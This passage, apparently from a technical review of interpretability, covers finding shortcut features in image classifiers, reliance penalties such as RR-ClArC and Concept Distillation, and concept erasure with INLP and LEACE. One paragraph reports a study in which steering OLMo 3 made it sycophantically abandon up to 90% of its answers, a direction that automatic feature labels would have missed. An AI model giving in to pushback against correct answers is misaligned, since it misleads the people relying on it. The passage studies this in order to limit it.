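To turn the chosen features into a concept direction, Fel and colleagues took 600 more X-rays and ranked them within each diagnosis by how active these features were. They treated the top 40% as having the shortcut and the bottom 40% as lacking it, and discarded the rest. This gave 240 pairs, which they used as the previous section described. With eight dimensions, the result captured about 98% of the length of the drain direction they had calculated from drain labels, whichever prompt they used.

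The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on data with equal numbers in all four groups. Fel and colleagues then retrained the readout with reliance penalties. Using the direction from drain labels, the penalties closed most of the gap. Using several dimensions based on the language model's choices, some of the penalties raised accuracy to 56.0% or higher.

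With only 25 patients in each test group, the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is fewer than six patients. The 95% confidence interval for 14 correct out of 25 (56%) runs from about 37% to 73%. Reporting the worst of four small groups also lowers the figure. A model with a true accuracy of 70% on every group would have an average worst-group accuracy of about 61% in tests of this size, because chance usually lowers at least one group's score. The evidence that the corrections helped is therefore reasonable, but the test is too small to show that any of them beat training on balanced data, which itself left the readout close to guessing on its worst group.

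The search also depended on drain labels, although the language model never received them. Fel and colleagues used the labels to choose equal numbers of X-rays with and without drains for the set of 600. They also chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which requires knowing who has a drain. A hospital that had never thought of drains could have run the three search steps, but it could not have built that balanced set or chosen the settings this way.

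### Concepts that a model uses but that seldom accompany the class

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts by comparing how strongly a model uses a concept with how often the concept appears alongside the class. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reproduces the computation across a network's layers. Each feature has an encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each later layer it adds to. The weight of the connection from one feature to another is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vectors, summed over the layers in between, with the second feature's encoder vector. Together, these connections form what they call a concept circuit.

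The weights come from the transcoder's parameters, so they are the same for every picture. But a connection with a large weight seldom matters if its two features are hardly ever active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by the share of inputs on which both features are active. A weight of 2 between features that are active together 5% of the time becomes 0.1, while a weight of 0.5 between features active together 60% of the time becomes 0.3.

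To check that these adjusted weights reflect what a model uses, they disabled the ten most heavily weighted concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes by replacing each activation with its average. The accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, fell from 60% to 22%. When they disabled random concepts instead, accuracy was 66%. Choosing the ten concepts by unadjusted weight lowered accuracy only to 48%, and choosing them by how often the features were active together lowered it to 50%. The accuracy of DINO, a network trained without labels, fell less, from 76% to 62%.

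To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues start with the feature that most influences a class score. They then collect pictures of the class from three datasets and look for concepts that have a high weight but are seldom active in those pictures. In a network trained on ImageNet, this method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found. They treat a concept that is often active as a sound reason for the prediction if its weight is high, and as something many classes share if its weight is low.

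These rules will sometimes fail. They would count a shortcut as a sound reason if it appeared in most pictures of the class, as water does in many photographs of waterbirds. One of the three datasets is ImageNet, so the comparison partly uses the same kind of pictures from which the network learned its shortcuts. The rules could make the opposite mistake in medicine, where a rare sign of disease can be excellent evidence but would look like a shortcut. Chen and colleagues show results for only two classes and do not estimate how often the method is wrong. They also acknowledge that a person still has to interpret the concepts, and that the connections do not fully capture cause and effect.

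Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for comparing pictures that a classifier confuses. A user might notice that the cats the classifier mistakes for dogs are mostly on grass, mark some patches of grass as a concept, and measure how strongly that concept is associated with each class and with the errors. The tool can also reveal gaps in the training data, such as the absence of black cats. But this approach needs mistakes to examine, and a model that detects drains rather than collapsed lungs may make very few on data where every collapsed lung has a drain.

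### How well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they added an artificial shortcut to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the shortcut, so they could check each explanation against a known answer.

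TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when those concepts were tested by name, but it did poorly on the blur even then. An auditor who had never thought of tags could test only the ordinary medical concepts. On those concepts, the TCAV scores of flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly, so they would not have revealed the shortcut.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present, but they often did so even for networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On the dog pictures, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that did not. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless someone also removes the tag and checks whether the prediction changes. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did.

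They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
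|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV scores only made people more hesitant, lowering the model's median rating from 4 to 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success, since no test is generally accepted.

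Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustering or searches through sparse-autoencoder features. Their test for unknown shortcuts was also stricter in one respect, because the simulated auditor had only images without the shortcut, whereas SpRAy and the CheXpert search use training images that contain it. The aeroplane padding suggests that this matters, since clustering found a pattern that people had missed in the individual heatmaps.

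But that padding is the only shortcut in these examples that the developers did not know about before a systematic search found it. Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tags when they ran SpRAy on the horse pictures. Fel and colleagues chose CheXpert because of its drains, and Chen and colleagues checked their results against known shortcuts. Known answers are useful for testing a method, but they also make it easier to recognise the right result among many candidates. The evidence so far supports only the claim that these searches can find visible shortcuts if someone checks the candidates.

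### Checking what a feature represents

A label such as "chest drain" is a hypothesis about a feature, based here on the five images that activate it most. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such hypotheses can serve as evidence about a model only if they can be proved wrong, other researchers can reproduce them, and they predict behavior in new conditions. They assess four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none meets all three standards.

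One example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose between a masculine and a feminine word for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect men, which would be harmless, or it might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession. The neuron is active on the same training sentences in both cases, so an auditor needs other sentences, such as one about a female doctor or a male nurse, to tell which it detects.

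The drain features raise the same question, because the drain and the disease always occur together in the training images. Penalising the directions built from the labels improved worst-group accuracy, which is useful evidence for the labels because the penalty could easily have failed to help. But a second search might produce a different list of shortcuts. Fel and colleagues made one request per feature for each prompt, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

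### Auditing language models

Language models process many kinds of text, so an auditor also has to check that a feature keeps its meaning across them. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing harmful requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text given to the same model. An audit that used only chats could therefore miss the behavior in other settings.

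Automatic labelling can also miss a direction that has a large effect. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy in OLMo 3, an openly available language model. They asked it factual questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and measured how often it changed them. They built a concept direction from pairs of replies in which the model either gave in or stood by its answer. The model abandoned as many as 90% of its answers when they added this direction, and none when they subtracted it. Subtracting a random direction lowered the share only to 43%.

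Fel and colleagues next collected the words on which this direction was most active at each layer and had another language model label them, without telling it what the direction was for. Most of the labels described formatting, standard phrases or the boundaries between passages. Labels about agreement appeared only in the first eight layers, where the direction responded to the opening words of the replies used to build it. An auditor who relied on the labels would probably have dismissed a direction that could make the model stop giving in altogether. Changing the activations and observing the output was more informative, and it led them to use a direction of this kind in later training to limit sycophancy.

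### What a clean audit establishes

An audit that finds no effect from a named concept can support a fairly precise claim. If an auditor adds a hospital tag to 300 X-rays and no prediction changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1% for similar X-rays and that kind of tag (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). A TCAV score with no significant effect supports a weaker claim, because the direction may be badly aligned or the concept may need several dimensions. Neither result covers proxies, such as the red cars in the insurance example, or a model that has been trained further since the audit.

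A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often the search would find a shortcut if one existed. Auditors can estimate this by adapting Adebayo and colleagues' design. They would train copies of the model on data with planted shortcuts, confirm that the copies rely on those shortcuts, and then ask someone who does not know what was planted to search the copies.

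For example, suppose the search finds the planted shortcut in 12 of 20 copies, a detection rate of 60%. If the auditor initially thought there was a 30% chance that the real model had a serious shortcut, a clean search lowers that chance to

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

This ignores false alarms. If a search found none of the planted shortcuts, the estimate would stay at 30%. The detection rate also depends on which shortcuts the auditors planted. If they planted only tags and stripes, the detection rate is a poor guide to whether the search would find a blurred background.

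## Penalising reliance on a concept during training

When an audit shows that a model relies on a concept it should ignore, engineers can retrain the model with a penalty on that reliance, so that it learns to fit the labels while responding as little as possible to the concept. Researchers first penalised reliance on individual pixels. Penalties on concepts apply the same mathematics in activation space.

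### From pixels to concepts

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask people to mark the parts of each training input that should not affect the answer. They write A_d = 1 if pixel d is irrelevant and A_d = 0 otherwise, and add this penalty to the loss for each picture x:

penalty(x) = λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k(x))²

Here p_k(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k. The derivative measures how quickly the predictions change when pixel d changes, so the penalty grows if the model responds to a marked pixel. Ross and colleagues decided against encouraging large derivatives at the relevant pixels instead, because a classifier far from its decision boundary should have small derivatives everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the derivatives at relevant pixels should be.

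Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of five by five pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network used the corners every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it used the top row instead. This took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

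They also describe a way to find alternative rules without any marks made in advance. After training one model, they mark whatever it responded to most and train another. On the tiny pictures, this produced a model that used the top row. The next model did no better than guessing because no accurate rule was left. An expert can then compare the accurate models and choose the one that uses the best rule.

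Pixel penalties work well when the shortcut and the object being classified occupy different pixels. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image in a dataset of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, and the network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% without the squares. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) reports that the pixel penalty raised accuracy on a similar dataset from about 53% to 99%. But when the shortcut was the digit's colour, accuracy stayed at 0.1%. The same pixels show the digit's colour and its shape, so no mask can separate the two.

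A concept direction can. If a mask marks a single pixel, the penalty is the squared derivative along that pixel's axis. Replacing the pixels with the activation f(x), and the pixel's axis with a concept direction v, gives the penalty that Dreyer and colleagues call RR-ClArC, for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation:

L_RR(x) = (∇h(f(x)) · v)²

The model minimises its ordinary training loss plus λ times the average of L_RR. The expression in brackets is S(x), the derivative from the TCAV test, and h is again the readout. The five waterbird photographs in the TCAV example had derivatives of 2.2, 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.2, so their average penalty is

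(4.84 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 1.44) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.32

The photograph with the derivative of 2.2 contributes almost three-quarters of this. Squaring also penalises negative derivatives, which occur when the model treats water as evidence against a waterbird.

Reducing this penalty requires the derivative of a derivative, which standard software can calculate with an extra backward pass. On the VGG-16 network, RR-ClArC increased training time by about 20%. The pixel penalty increased training time by about 73%, because it has to follow the gradient all the way back to the input. RR-ClArC also takes less human work, because people only have to label which pictures contain the concept.

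### When the labels fit both the bird and the background

A small example shows how a penalty can settle a question that the labels leave open. Let the label be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The model receives two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and in the training data both always equal the label. Its score is

score = w₁ × bird + w₂ × background

The squared error on every training picture is (1 − w₁ − w₂)², so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. They behave very differently on a waterbird over land, where the bird is +1 and the background is −1:

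| Bird weight w₁ | Background weight w₂ | Training error | Score for a waterbird over land | Penalty w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

If both weights start at zero, ordinary training sets both to 0.5, because the two inputs are identical and the weights receive identical updates. When the bird and background disagree, the score is 0 and the model can only guess.

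Adding the penalty changes the loss to

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λw₂²

Neither term can be negative, so the loss reaches zero only when w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. Any positive λ gives this solution, although training takes longer to reach it if λ is small. Fel and colleagues prove a general version for linear readouts on fixed activations. If some readout fits the labels as well as possible without using the concept direction, a penalty of any strength leads to such a readout.

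They also point out that the penalty has to use the gradient of the score. A penalty on the gradient of the training error would not help, because that gradient is zero when a model fits perfectly, even if the model uses only the background.

The strength matters more when the shortcut is better evidence than the intended feature. Suppose the bird input is blurred, so that it equals the label plus noise with a variance of 0.25, while the background still matches the label exactly. The average loss is now

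(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25w₁² + λw₂²

and the best weights depend on λ:

| λ | Bird weight | Background weight | Average score for a waterbird over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

With λ = 0.1, the model still misclassifies the typical waterbird over land. Similarly, for the surgeons' ink marks described earlier, a weak penalty would leave much of the reliance in place, and a strong one would lower accuracy on pictures from the same source.

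### Correcting a trained network

RR-ClArC starts with a network that has already learned the shortcut and trains it with the penalty for ten more epochs (passes through the data). Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to the one where they measured the concept direction, so that the direction stays accurate. The correction can therefore change only how the upper layers use the concept. Dreyer and colleagues suggest unfreezing the network afterwards and training it further on clean data.

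They tested the method on four datasets. For three of them, they added one of the artifacts described earlier (the hidden message, the extra brightness or the timestamp) to training pictures from one class only, and then to every picture in a test set. The fourth dataset, CelebA, already contains a shortcut, because people in collars seldom have blond hair. There the test used only pictures with collars. The table gives accuracy on these tests before and after correction, in per cent:

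| Dataset and shortcut | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, hidden message | 34.9 → 57.0 | 56.8 → 71.2 | 62.9 → 75.6 |
| Bone Age (hand X-rays), brightness | 49.8 → 77.7 | 46.3 → 74.2 | 44.3 → 70.3 |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 43.5 → 62.6 | 52.9 → 64.0 | 53.2 → 70.8 |
| CelebA, collar | 82.8 → 92.6 | 58.3 → 75.3 | 58.3 → 77.6 |

Accuracy improved in all twelve cases, by 10 to 28 percentage points. On ordinary test pictures, it fell by at most 5.5 points and in several cases hardly changed.

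Dreyer and colleagues also tried three other corrections, and none beat RR-ClArC in any of the twelve cases, though one tied with it. The pixel penalty came close on CelebA (91.2% with VGG-16), where a collar has a definite location. For the brightened X-rays, the mask had to cover the whole picture, and VGG-16's accuracy stayed at 49.8%. P-ClArC suppresses the concept direction when the model is in use. It reached 77.4% on the X-rays with VGG-16 but only 35.1% with EfficientNet-B0, worse than no correction. A-ClArC, which adds the artifact's direction to the activations during training so that it stops being informative, was more consistent but usually removed less of the problem.

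The corrections were often incomplete. After RR-ClArC, VGG-16 classified 74.3% of ordinary skin-lesion images correctly but only 57.0% of those with the hidden message. The message is almost invisible, so a network that ignored it should be about equally accurate on both. Yet the network's TCAV score for the message was 0.49, which would normally suggest that the message had no consistent influence. TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, and here it took them along the same direction that the penalty had trained the network to ignore. Adding the artifact to images and checking whether the predictions change is a better test.

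The penalty's strength, λ, also needs tuning. Dreyer and colleagues chose it on a validation set and found that accuracy on pictures with the artifact rose with λ up to a point and then fell. They expect a strong penalty to do more damage if the direction is inaccurate or overlaps with useful features.

### Correcting one class

A concept may be a shortcut for one class and good evidence for another. A timestamp should not make a network recognise a tench, which is a fish, but glowing digits are useful for recognising a digital clock. For a network with a separate score h_k for each class, Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each score by a number m_k before taking the gradient:

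L_RR(x) = (∇[Σ_k m_k h_k(f(x))] · v)²

RR-ClArC can penalise the timestamp's effect on "tench" alone by setting m to 1 for that class and 0 for every other class. The test of this used classes whose scores rose sharply when a timestamp was added, including "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "menu". Correcting only "tench" preserved accuracy on these classes. A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered it substantially, because they change the activations that every class uses. Applying RR-ClArC to all classes at once caused similar losses.

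To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues choose each m_k at random from +1 and −1 for every picture. If every m_k were 1, opposite effects would cancel. A concept that raises one class score at a rate of 2 and lowers another at the same rate would give a sum of zero and no penalty. With random signs, half of the choices give a penalty of 0 and the other half give (2 + 2)² = 16. The average is 8, the sum of the two squared derivatives, so balancing one class against another no longer avoids the penalty.

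### Concept Distillation and wanted concepts

A biased network may also have a poor representation of the concept that engineers want to remove. Gupta and colleagues therefore use DINO, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, as a teacher. They pass 50 to 150 concept images through DINO and train a small network to translate DINO's activations into the activation space of the model they want to correct. They then fit the concept direction to the translated activations.

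Their penalty differs from RR-ClArC's in two ways. It uses the gradient of a loss instead of a class score, and it measures only the angle between that gradient and the concept direction:

L_C(x) = |cos(∇L(f(x)), v)|

Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) and the concept direction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared dot product is 4.84 and the cosine is about 0.98. If the gradient halves to (1, 0.5), the squared dot product falls to 1.21 but the cosine stays the same, because the model's dependence on the concept relative to everything else hasn't changed. Using the cosine therefore prevents a model from lowering the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, and the penalty doesn't fade as the training error gets smaller.

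Gupta and colleagues replace the training error with a prototype loss for layers in the middle of a network. They group the activations of each class into clusters, and the loss is the average distance from an activation to the cluster centres for its class. With a single centre, its gradient points along the line between the centre and the activation, so the penalty discourages pictures of the same class from differing along the concept direction. The calculation does not involve the readout, so the penalty affects reliance only indirectly, by changing what the layer encodes.

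One test of the method used handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour during training and the colours were reversed in the test. The uncorrected network was right 0.1% of the time. The concept penalty raised this to 27.0% without the teacher and 41.8% with it. Adding a pixel penalty as well raised it to 50.9%. The best of three earlier methods reached 31.0%. When the shortcut was a texture, the concept penalty and the teacher raised accuracy from 11.2% to 48.8%, while the earlier methods stayed between 10% and 12%.

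The improvement was smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to identify gender. The training set contained young women and old men, and the test set contained old women and young men. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%, which is still poor for a choice between two answers.

These corrections may also have gone too far. Gupta and colleagues report a large reduction in sensitivity because the TCAV score fell from 0.78 to 0.13 for age and from 0.52 to 0.21 for colour. But a score of 0.5 is neutral, and 0.13 is further from it than 0.78 is. Age may now push the output in the opposite direction for most pictures. The scores do not measure how strong this effect is.

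The teacher can also be biased. When Gupta and colleagues trained a teacher on the coloured digits, the student's accuracy fell from 40.5% to 23.6% as the share of biased pictures in the teacher's data rose from 5% to 100%. With a teacher trained only on biased pictures, the student did slightly worse than with no teacher.

The same loss can be reversed to make a model rely more on a concept, since minimising 1 − L_C turns the gradient towards the concept direction. The cosine suits this purpose because it cannot exceed 1. A reward for large squared derivatives would have no upper limit, so engineers would have to decide how large the derivatives should be, a problem that Ross and colleagues avoided. LCRReg (2025) and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reward reliance on wanted concepts. This can help when nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts, but someone must know which concepts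 are sound reasons for the answer.

Concept penalties can also be applied to models other than classifiers. Gupta and colleagues applied theirs to a network that separates a photograph into the colours of the materials and the light falling on them. Changes in lighting should not affect the material colours. Applying the penalty to the material-colour output reduced its mean squared error from 0.066 to 0.052, whereas training the original network for longer raised the error to 0.080.

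### Four ways to measure reliance

The derivative is only one way to measure how an output responds to a concept. Fel and colleagues put several measures into a common form. Each compares the readout's score for an activation before and after a change along the concept direction, and the penalty is the average square of the result.

The résumé screener from the first section shows how they differ. The readout that relies on gender has a weight of 0.5 on gender (+1 or −1) and 2 on experience. Assume equal numbers of men and women. The last column gives the average penalty before multiplying by λ:

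| Penalty | What it measures | Average square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes along the gender direction | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | That rate, multiplied by the applicant's own position along the direction | 0.25 |
| Noise | The change in score after adding a random amount along the direction (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.01 |
| Shuffle | The change in score after replacing the applicant's position with that of another applicant | 0.50 |

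For shuffle, half of the replacements leave the gender number unchanged and the other half change the score by 1, so the average is 0.5. All four penalties are zero for the readout with weights (0, 2). With a linear readout and fixed activations, the penalties differ only by a constant factor, which changing λ can offset.

The gradient and shuffle penalties can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the score is tanh(5g), where g, the gender number, is either −1 or +1. The curve is almost flat at both values. Its gradient is below 0.001 for every applicant, so the gradient penalty is almost zero. But replacing a woman's gender number with a man's changes the score by about 2, which the shuffle penalty detects. Adding noise to g would also miss the problem if the noise were too small to reach the steep part of the curve.

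Penalising gradient × input has a different weakness. If the layers below the readout are also being trained, training can reduce the penalty by moving every applicant's gender number towards zero. The model then stops encoding gender along that direction instead of learning to ignore it.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Fel and colleagues tested these penalties on their version of Waterbirds, which resembles the two-weight example because bird and background match in all 2,066 training pictures. Many standard corrections give extra weight to the rare pictures in which bird and background don't match, but this training set has none. The test set shows each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds, making 512 pictures. Each combination of bird and background has 128 pictures, so one picture changes worst-group accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

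The paired pictures of 64 birds described earlier provide the information that separates bird from background. They include waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, but the calculation of the direction never uses the bird's class.

When only a readout was trained on top of a frozen DINOv2, all seven penalties tested raised worst-group accuracy above 95% for a linear readout and above 94% for a nonlinear one. The penalties gave closely matching results for linear readouts, as the paper's proof predicts.

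They then trained all of DINOv2, recalculating the direction every 100 steps. Applying the penalty at the last layer gave the worst-group accuracy of 93% to 97.7% mentioned earlier, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training. The choice of penalty mattered more at block 9, where gradient × input did worst and shuffle did best.

To see what the trained networks responded to, Fel and colleagues also generated pictures that would give the highest possible score for each class. Branches and water dominated the pictures for the network with ordinary training, while those for the networks trained with penalties mainly showed parts of birds. Similarly, heatmaps for waterbirds over land covered much of the background with ordinary training but concentrated on the bird with penalties.

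The gap of more than 40 points is far too large to be due to chance in the test set, and the figures are averages over three training runs. This is strong evidence that a reliance penalty can determine which of two features a model relies on when the labels fit both. But the background in Waterbirds is unusually easy to isolate, because researchers can paste the same bird onto land and water. Goodfire, the company that developed the penalties, also ran the tests. The result would be more convincing if an outside group replicated it, preferably with a concept that is harder to edit.

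### Rules that depend on another concept

Sometimes a model should ignore a concept only in certain circumstances. Fel and colleagues express such rules by switching a reliance term on or off for each picture:

rule(x) = Σ_k 1[c_k(x) > 0] × S_k(x)²

Here c_k(x) is the activation of a context concept, and the bracket equals 1 if that concept is active and 0 otherwise. S_k(x) measures reliance on the attribute that the rule controls. Adding the term to the loss discourages this reliance, and subtracting the term encourages it.

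They tried this with readouts on a frozen DINOv3 network, using pictures from a small part of ImageNet. The contexts and attributes were among the 300 features of a sparse autoencoder, about 16 of which were active at a time. For example, they trained a readout for the dog breed English springer to rely on the tongue when it is visible and on the ears otherwise, without anyone having to mark tongues or ears in the pictures.

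One rule for recognising golf balls was to rely on the tee if there is one and on the ball otherwise. Fel and colleagues tested this rule by covering parts of the picture. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the "golf ball" score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a second readout, trained to rely on the ball, covering the ball lowered the score by about 50% and covering the tee did not lower it. In pictures without a tee, the two readouts behaved alike.

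They also trained pairs of readouts to rely on different parts of the same pictures. For "chainsaw", the readout trained to rely on wood lost about 75% of its score when the wood was covered and hardly changed when the saw was covered. The readout trained to rely on the saw lost about 63% when the saw was covered, and its score rose when the wood was covered. For "parachute", the readout trained to rely on the canopy lost about 29% when the canopy was covered, and the one trained to rely on the person lost about 60% when the person was covered. The original readout lost about 7% in either case.

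These tests show that the rules changed what the readouts depended on, and they are stronger evidence of this than a heatmap alone. They do not show that the rules made the readouts more accurate, and wood is weak evidence that something is a chainsaw. Another golf-ball rule required the readout to rely on a watermark whenever one was present, and covering the watermark then lowered the score by about 33%. The method enforces bad rules as readily as good ones. Gupta and colleagues warn that their own loss could be used to introduce a bias deliberately.

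## Removing a concept from the representation

Erasure edits a model's activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect a concept in them. A reliance penalty, by contrast, trains the model to ignore the concept but may leave it in the activations. Most forms of erasure need no retraining, so engineers can apply them to a finished model. But the edit makes the concept unavailable to all later layers, including any part of the model that uses it legitimately.

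### Projection and affine editing

The simplest edit is projection, which subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the concept direction. For an activation z and a direction v of length 1, the edited activation is

z′ = z − (z · v)v

If v is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). In the résumé screener from the first section, where the first number stands for gender, (+1, 3) and (−1, 3) both become (0, 3). The readout with weights (0.5, 2) then gives both applicants a score of 6, instead of 6.5 and 5.5. It still has a weight on gender, but that weight no longer affects anyone's score.

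Zero works well here because it lies halfway between the two groups. Suppose instead that the first number averages 6 for men and 4 for women. Projection would set it to 0 for everyone, a value that the layers above may never have received during training, and they could respond unpredictably. Affine editing moves the number to a chosen value b instead:

z′ = z − (z · v − b)v

With b at the midpoint, 5, the activations (6, 3) and (4, 3) both become (5, 3).

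P-ClArC, the projective variant of ClArC, uses the same formula but sets b to the average for images without the artifact. The readout then receives similar input for a picture with a timestamp and an ordinary picture, at least along that direction.

### Repeated projection

If the direction comes from a probe, one projection can leave part of the concept in the representation. In the two-number example used earlier, z₁ is the concept plus noise, z₂ is the noise alone, and the best detector has weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves only the sum z₁ + z₂, which is −4 or 4 without the concept and −3 or 5 with it. A new probe with a cut-off at 4.5 still classifies three of the four inputs correctly.

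In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a probe, projects out its weights, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no probe does better than guessing. In the example, the second round removes the last remaining dimension, which erases the concept along with all other information.

Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), solves the problem in one step because it leaves only z₂, which is −2 or 2 whether or not the concept is present. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly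 chosen words less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped word associations, but the researchers doubt that it removes subtler forms of bias.

### LEACE and equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this kind of erasure succeeds, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, if and only if the average activation is the same for every group. When the averages are equal, any linear score has the same average in each group, because a group's average score is the score of its average activation. A classifier can use any difference between the averages to predict the group.

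This result concerns classifiers' performance under a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank people better than chance. Suppose three men score −1, −1 and 2, and three women all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man two-thirds of the time. The score's AUROC as a detector of women is therefore two-thirds, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

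Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

z′ = z − d × [w · (z − z̄)] ÷ (w · d)

where d is the difference of means, w holds the weights of the least-squares probe, and z̄ is the average activation. The probe estimates how strongly each activation expresses the concept, and the edit removes that amount along the direction in which the concept moves activations. In the two-number example, w is (1, −1), d is (1, 0) and z̄ is (0.5, 0). The table compares LEACE with an affine edit that sets z₁ to its average:

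| Concept | Original | z₁ set to its average | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | (−2, −2) | (0.5, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| off | (2, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| on | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| on | (3, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |

After either edit, the activations with the concept are identical to those without it. But LEACE moves each activation by only 0.5, so the average squared change is 0.25, compared with 4.25 for the other edit. LEACE also preserves the noise in z₁, which in a real network might be useful information about something else.

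Belrose and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. With 18 categories, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category. The choice of method also changed where BERT appeared to rely on grammar. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE damaged them most at layer 11.

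The researchers then tested whether LEACE made a classifier fairer. The classifier used BERT's activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. For each profession, they compared how often it correctly recognised women and men. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so a classifier trained after erasure can recover much of the bias.

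### When the concept and the task overlap

Erasure also removes useful information if the concept direction and the task direction overlap. Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0) and the task direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Projecting out the concept turns the task direction into (0, 0.8), which has 80% of the original length. In general, the remaining share is √(1 − cosine²), which is about 44% at a cosine of 0.9.

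A readout that keeps its old weights loses more than this. With weights (0.6, 0.8), its response to a step along the task direction falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Refitting the readout can recover some of that loss but cannot restore the part of the activation that the projection deleted.

A correlation in the data can cause overlap even if the network represents the two concepts separately. In the contaminated Waterbirds example described earlier, water contributes (1, 0) and a waterbird contributes (0, 1), but the difference of means is (1, 0.9). After projecting out that direction, a readout that uses only the second number gives these scores:

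| Picture | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
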